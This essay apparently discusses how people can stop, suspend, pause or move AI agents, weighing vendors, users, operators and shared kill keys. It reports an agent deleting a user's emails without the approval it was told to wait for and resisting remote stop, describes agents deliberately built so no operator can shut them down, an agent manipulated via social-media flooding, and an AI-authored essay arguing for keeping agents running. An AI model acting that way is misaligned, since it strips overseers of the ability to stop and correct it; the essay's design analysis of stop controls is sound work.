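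The two sides disagree partly about how often stop orders are wrong. Suppose a vendor suspends 1,000 assistants in a month, 50 of them by mistake. If every suspended assistant could move elsewhere intact, the 50 users affected by mistakes would keep their assistants, but the 950 assistants that the vendor had good reason to stop would also start up again. If none could move, those 50 users might lose years of notes. A good rule has to help users whose assistants were suspended by mistake without letting the rest restart.

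### A vendor suspends an assistant

Suppose the consultant has moved her assistant to a vendor that supplies the server, the memory and the model. On Friday evening the vendor's fraud filter flags a batch of her invoices and suspends the account. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that an account ban can halt a hosted agent instantly. She has work due on Monday, and her notes are on the vendor's server.

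A customer whose vendor has suspended her AI assistant argues that the assistant's notes are her business records and that the vendor has not explained what she did wrong. The vendor replies that the notes may contain the cause of the problem, such as an instruction planted by a fraudster, and that restarting the assistant elsewhere would undo the suspension.

The vendor can largely meet both claims by keeping the assistant stopped, revoking its logins and giving her a copy of the files. She can then read her notes and answer her clients herself on Monday. The files can't send an invoice until someone connects them to a model and gives the new assistant access to her accounts. European law entitles her to much of the data in them.

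The consultant should still expect missed reminders and a different writing style. An essay by astral100, an AI agent, divides an agent into three parts: decision rules, which can move today; schedules and triggers, which could move in principle; and the model, which can't move. Another agent quoted in the essay says that moving its data store would transfer its memories "without her reflexes". The essay concludes that an agent with the same memories but a different model is a different individual, whereas Zhao and Zhao would count it as the same agent. The consultant doesn't have to settle that question.

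The vendor's best reply is that some suspended customers are fraudsters, and their assistants' files may include lists of victims and messages that worked on them. The vendor could reasonably withhold files it is investigating, as long as it told the customer which ones and had a person review the decision within a few days. Customers can reduce the damage from a mistaken suspension by regularly exporting their notes without the logins.

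If the model provider alone had suspended the user, she could switch her assistant to another model. That protects her from an arbitrary decision, but to stop real fraud, the provider would also have to warn the host or the services the assistant uses.

### An agent ignores a stop request

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone. She wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent "like I was defusing a bomb", as quoted in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*.

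Fortune (2026) also reported the incident and Yue's position at Meta, but all the public accounts rely on what she said. They disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Yue wrote that she watched the deletions happen, so the agent probably did delete some, but the number is uncertain. The accounts agree that her remote commands failed and that she had to stop the agent at the computer.

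Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval during context compaction, in which a program shortens an old conversation to fit the model's input. The instruction was just a sentence in that conversation. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to stay running. The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. If that inbox was small enough never to trigger compaction, the test could not have exposed the fault.

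Yue owned the computer and sent the stop request, so nobody disputed her right to stop the agent. The conflict is harder to resolve if the request comes from someone else. Suppose the consultant's assistant runs on a computer in her home and sends one of her clients 300 false invoices overnight. The client wants it to stop immediately, but the consultant may have moved it home so that no outsider could switch it off.

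The most reliable controls in both situations bypass the model. The program around the model can carry out a stop command without first passing it to the model. The email provider can revoke the assistant's access, and the account's owner can usually request this from a phone. The provider can also block the false invoices, so the client doesn't need a way to shut down the assistant on the consultant's home computer.

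Prevention would have been better still, but it makes the assistant less useful. With read-only access to her email, Yue's agent couldn't have deleted anything, but she would have had to tidy the inbox herself. A limit of 20 deletions an hour, enforced by the email service, would have kept the damage small, but clearing 5,000 unwanted emails would then take more than ten days. A remote stop channel also gives intruders another way to interfere, so it should only be able to stop the agent.

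Supporters of local control can fairly reply that the local stop was the one that worked. Yue didn't need anyone's permission to end a process on her own machine. But she did need to be able to reach it, and if she had been on a train, the agent could have done much more damage before she stopped it.

### An agent works offline

Suppose an agent on a cargo ship adjusts the cooling of refrigerated containers and orders supplies. Its permission to run must be renewed by satellite every 24 hours, and the link fails for six days. If the host enforces the limit, the agent stops within a day of the failure, and a shipment of vaccines may spoil. The risk is greater in a hospital, where an agent might be monitoring patients' oxygen levels when the network fails.

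Some organisations disconnect their systems on purpose. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, describes running a domestically built model in an air-gapped data centre, which has no connection to outside networks. An institution that does this isn't exposed to Anthropic's policy decisions or US export controls. Thoughtworks considers this a valuable guarantee for defence, finance and public services. The same isolation would also block an urgent stop order from the model's developer.

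When a ship loses its link to land, the captain wants the agent on board to keep running until the link returns, but the operator on land wants it to stop when its permission runs out. The captain is responsible for the cargo and can see what is happening on board. The operator can't, but may have learned of a fault in the agent that the crew has no way of noticing.

This agent needs separate expiry times for its different permissions. The operator could let it adjust the cooling within a fixed temperature range for 14 days, but order supplies for only 24 hours at a time. After the first day offline it would lose permission to order, so any queued orders would not go out when the link returned. The captain would have a switch that shut down the agent and handed the cooling to an ordinary thermostat.

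If the operator discovered a fault on the first day, the agent could keep cooling the containers badly for almost two weeks unless the crew intervened. The fixed range would limit the harm. The ship would also need a working thermostat, and the crew would have to practise using the switch.

One objection is that nobody should give a job that must never stop to an agent whose permission can expire. This is largely right for refrigeration, since a thermostat can do the essential work. It's less convincing for the hospital. The fallback for an agent that notices unusual patterns in patients' readings is a nurse who checks more often, and there may not be enough nurses. The host could sound an alarm 12 hours before the permission expired, so that staff had time to arrange cover. A doctor could also be allowed to extend the permission once, for a fixed period, while the network was down.

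### A stop arrives in the middle of a transaction

Suppose the consultant's assistant is running on a travel company's server, where it is rebooking a trip for 12 of her client's employees. It has cancelled the old tickets but hasn't bought the new ones. She then learns that a fraudster may have altered its memory and orders it to stop.

She doesn't want an agent she distrusts to spend any more money. Her client wants 12 tickets. The travel company is holding seats it could sell to someone else, and wants the assistant to either finish the booking or release them.

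A host could handle a stop the way Zhao and Zhao's procedure handles the start of a move. It could refuse new tasks, give the assistant 60 seconds to finish its current step, and then end the process. It could then send the consultant a list of what the assistant had and hadn't done, so that a person could buy the tickets.

Whether she should wait those 60 seconds depends on why she is stopping the assistant. Suppose a corrupted assistant could waste $20,000 in that time, while sorting out an interrupted booking would cost $400. Waiting and stopping immediately then have the same expected cost if the chance of corruption is 2 per cent (400 ÷ 20,000). If the stop is for routine maintenance and she puts that chance at 0.1 per cent, the expected cost of waiting is only $20. If she has had a warning and puts it at 30 per cent, the expected cost rises to $6,000, and she should stop the assistant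 at once.

The host needs two commands, one to stop the agent after its current step and one to stop it immediately. The operator should choose between them, and the host should define what counts as a step. Otherwise a faulty agent could keep running by never finishing its current step.

The travel company could reply that an immediate stop makes people who did nothing wrong bear the consequences of her suspicions. Her contract could require her to pay for the seats the company held. She could also have the assistant buy the new tickets before cancelling the old ones. An interruption might then leave her with cancellation fees, but nobody would be stranded.

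### An agent alone holds its keys

Some developers deliberately build agents that no operator can stop. These agents run in trusted hardware, which holds the only copy of the keys to their money and accounts. To find out why people want this, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten recorded talks, mostly from a 2025 Ethereum conference. They recruited the interviewees through known developers and referrals, so the study is better evidence of builders' views than of the public's.

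The builders' main motive was distrust of other people. In a cryptocurrency project run by humans, the founders can suddenly sell their own tokens and leave other investors with worthless ones. One developer said people trusted these agents because the agents held the keys, so no human could sell off the tokens. Others valued an agent that would carry out a community's decisions without waiting for someone to wake up and approve a payment.

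Hu and colleagues argue that removing human control prevents the founders from taking the money, but also prevents anyone from correcting a language model that makes a mistake or is tricked. They give an example from Spore.fun, a project in which agents issue their own tokens and create new agents. People flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a token until it believed it owned the token. A kill switch would let someone intervene in such a case, but investors would then have to trust whoever held it.

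A Spore.fun developer told Hu and colleagues that the project has a kill switch, which stops the server from running an agent if the market value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. But Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the original developers cannot end these agents after launch. Both statements can be true if the switch is automatic and nobody can trigger it by hand. However, it responds only to a falling token price, so it would not stop an agent that was making money by defrauding people.

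An agent that holds its own keys still depends on things that other people control. The owner of the machine it runs on can shut the agent down. Several interviewees said people could also deactivate an agent by withdrawing the services it uses, and one expected most current agents to collapse without data feeds or API access. Allen and colleagues agree that a cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but doesn't free the agent from human control, since operators can still shut down its models or infrastructure.

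Shutting down an agent gets harder when many people own the machines it runs on. *Sovereign Agents* describes a range from an ordinary cloud server, whose owner can end the agent, to networks in which no single party can. The owners would have to act together, and those whose machines are sealed might not know what they were running. Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish two problems in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a responsible person. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities can find and punish that person, but the system keeps running.

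Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that makes payments hard to trace, has been cited as an example of an incapacitation gap. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. Sanctions did sharply reduce its use, because intermediaries complied with them. Tornado Cash is probably harder to stop than an AI agent, because the whole Ethereum network runs it, whereas an agent needs a language model on particular machines and somebody to pay for them.

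So far, accounts of this conflict are mostly warnings about the future. The blog Hyperdimensional predicts that agents that cannot be shut down at any single point will eventually appear. It notes that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident took no steps to survive a shutdown, so they were not yet of this kind.

An agent that holds its own keys may also outlive its owner. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine a technical standard from 2035 that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They used language models to play the standard's defenders and attackers, and found that each safeguard created something new to attack. For example, a false report of an owner's death could give a thief control of her agents. They expect control to end up with outside services, such as companies that can freeze the digital money they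 issue. The paper is design fiction, so it can suggest weaknesses but not show how likely they are.

The most promising control is one that builders add before launch. An interviewee suggested letting a group jointly freeze an agent. The group should be able to pause the agent but not spend its money, since investors mainly fear theft. A freeze could still lock up investors' savings, so the agent's program could return deposits automatically if the freeze lasted more than, say, 30 days.

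Builders can reply that someone could bribe or threaten the group, so investors would again have to trust people. They would be trusting the group with much less, however, because a corrupt group could delay access to the money but couldn't take it. The people an unstoppable agent might defraud, unlike its investors, also don't choose to accept that risk, which seems a good enough reason to require some way of stopping it.

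### Moving data without permissions

In the example of 1,000 suspensions, the vendor could give all the users their notes but withhold the assistants' logins, much as Letta and elizaOS leave managed secrets out of their exports. The 50 innocent users would recover most of what they needed. The other 950 would get their notes too, but their assistants couldn't act until someone gave them new access.

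The next vendor might grant that access without knowing about the suspension. The old vendor could attach a signed notice explaining the suspension, but the 50 innocent users would then carry a false accusation from company to company. The notice could expire after 30 days unless a person had reviewed and confirmed it.

A dishonest user could delete the notice. The new vendor could refuse any assistant that arrived without signed documents from its last vendor, but that would also shut out people who had been running an assistant on their own computers. It would be better to accept the files and start every incoming assistant with few permissions, whatever its history.

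### Using only hosts that enforce stops

An operator could send an agent only to hosts that had agreed to carry out stop orders, and withhold the key to its files from all other hosts. The operator could test each host by sending it a harmless agent and timing how long the host took to stop that agent.

This could bring back the dependence that portability is meant to remove. If only three large cloud companies qualified, the consultant could leave one only by moving to one of the other two. Any host that passed the test should therefore qualify, including a small firm or the user's own computer.

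Passing the test would not prove that a host was honest, so the operator would still need a way to cut off the agent's accounts from outside.

### Sharing the stop keys

Suppose five people hold keys that can stop an agent, and the operator has to decide how many of them must agree. Each holder responds within ten minutes 80 per cent of the time. Each also has a 5 per cent chance, over a year, of giving in to a bribe or threat to stop the agent wrongly. If the holders act independently, the results are:

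| Holders who must agree | Chance of a stop within ten minutes | Chance in a year that enough holders would back a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.1% |

Requiring two holders prevents most wrongful stops and causes little delay. Restarting the agent could require three, since a restart is rarely as urgent as a stop.

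The holders would have to be independent. If three of them worked for the vendor, one manager could pressure all three. They would also have to respond when needed. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* lists low participation among the known weaknesses of shared control, along with voting systems that give the richest members the most power. Even so, Hu and Rong note that under shared control, people could still act together to override the agent.

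### Pausing safely

A pause is easier to reverse than a deletion, so it does less harm when the stop order is a mistake. astral100's essay similarly proposes a reserve fund for agents whose operators disappear or stop paying. The fund would keep the agent running for a set period while its contacts looked for a new custodian. If nobody came forward, the agent would wind down, but its data would remain.

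astral100 admits to an interest in the matter, as an agent that would benefit, and concedes that preserving an agent also preserves whatever has gone wrong with it. The weak point of the proposal is the period in which the agent keeps running with nobody responsible for it. For most agents it would be safer to pause during the search, since the memory would survive either way. An agent doing essential work, like the one on the ship, could continue with only the permissions that work required.

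A pause should also have a deadline by which the consultant either approves the assistant's return or deletes it. Otherwise she could end up with several forgotten assistants on different servers, any of which someone might restart by accident. She should revoke an assistant's logins as soon as she pauses it.
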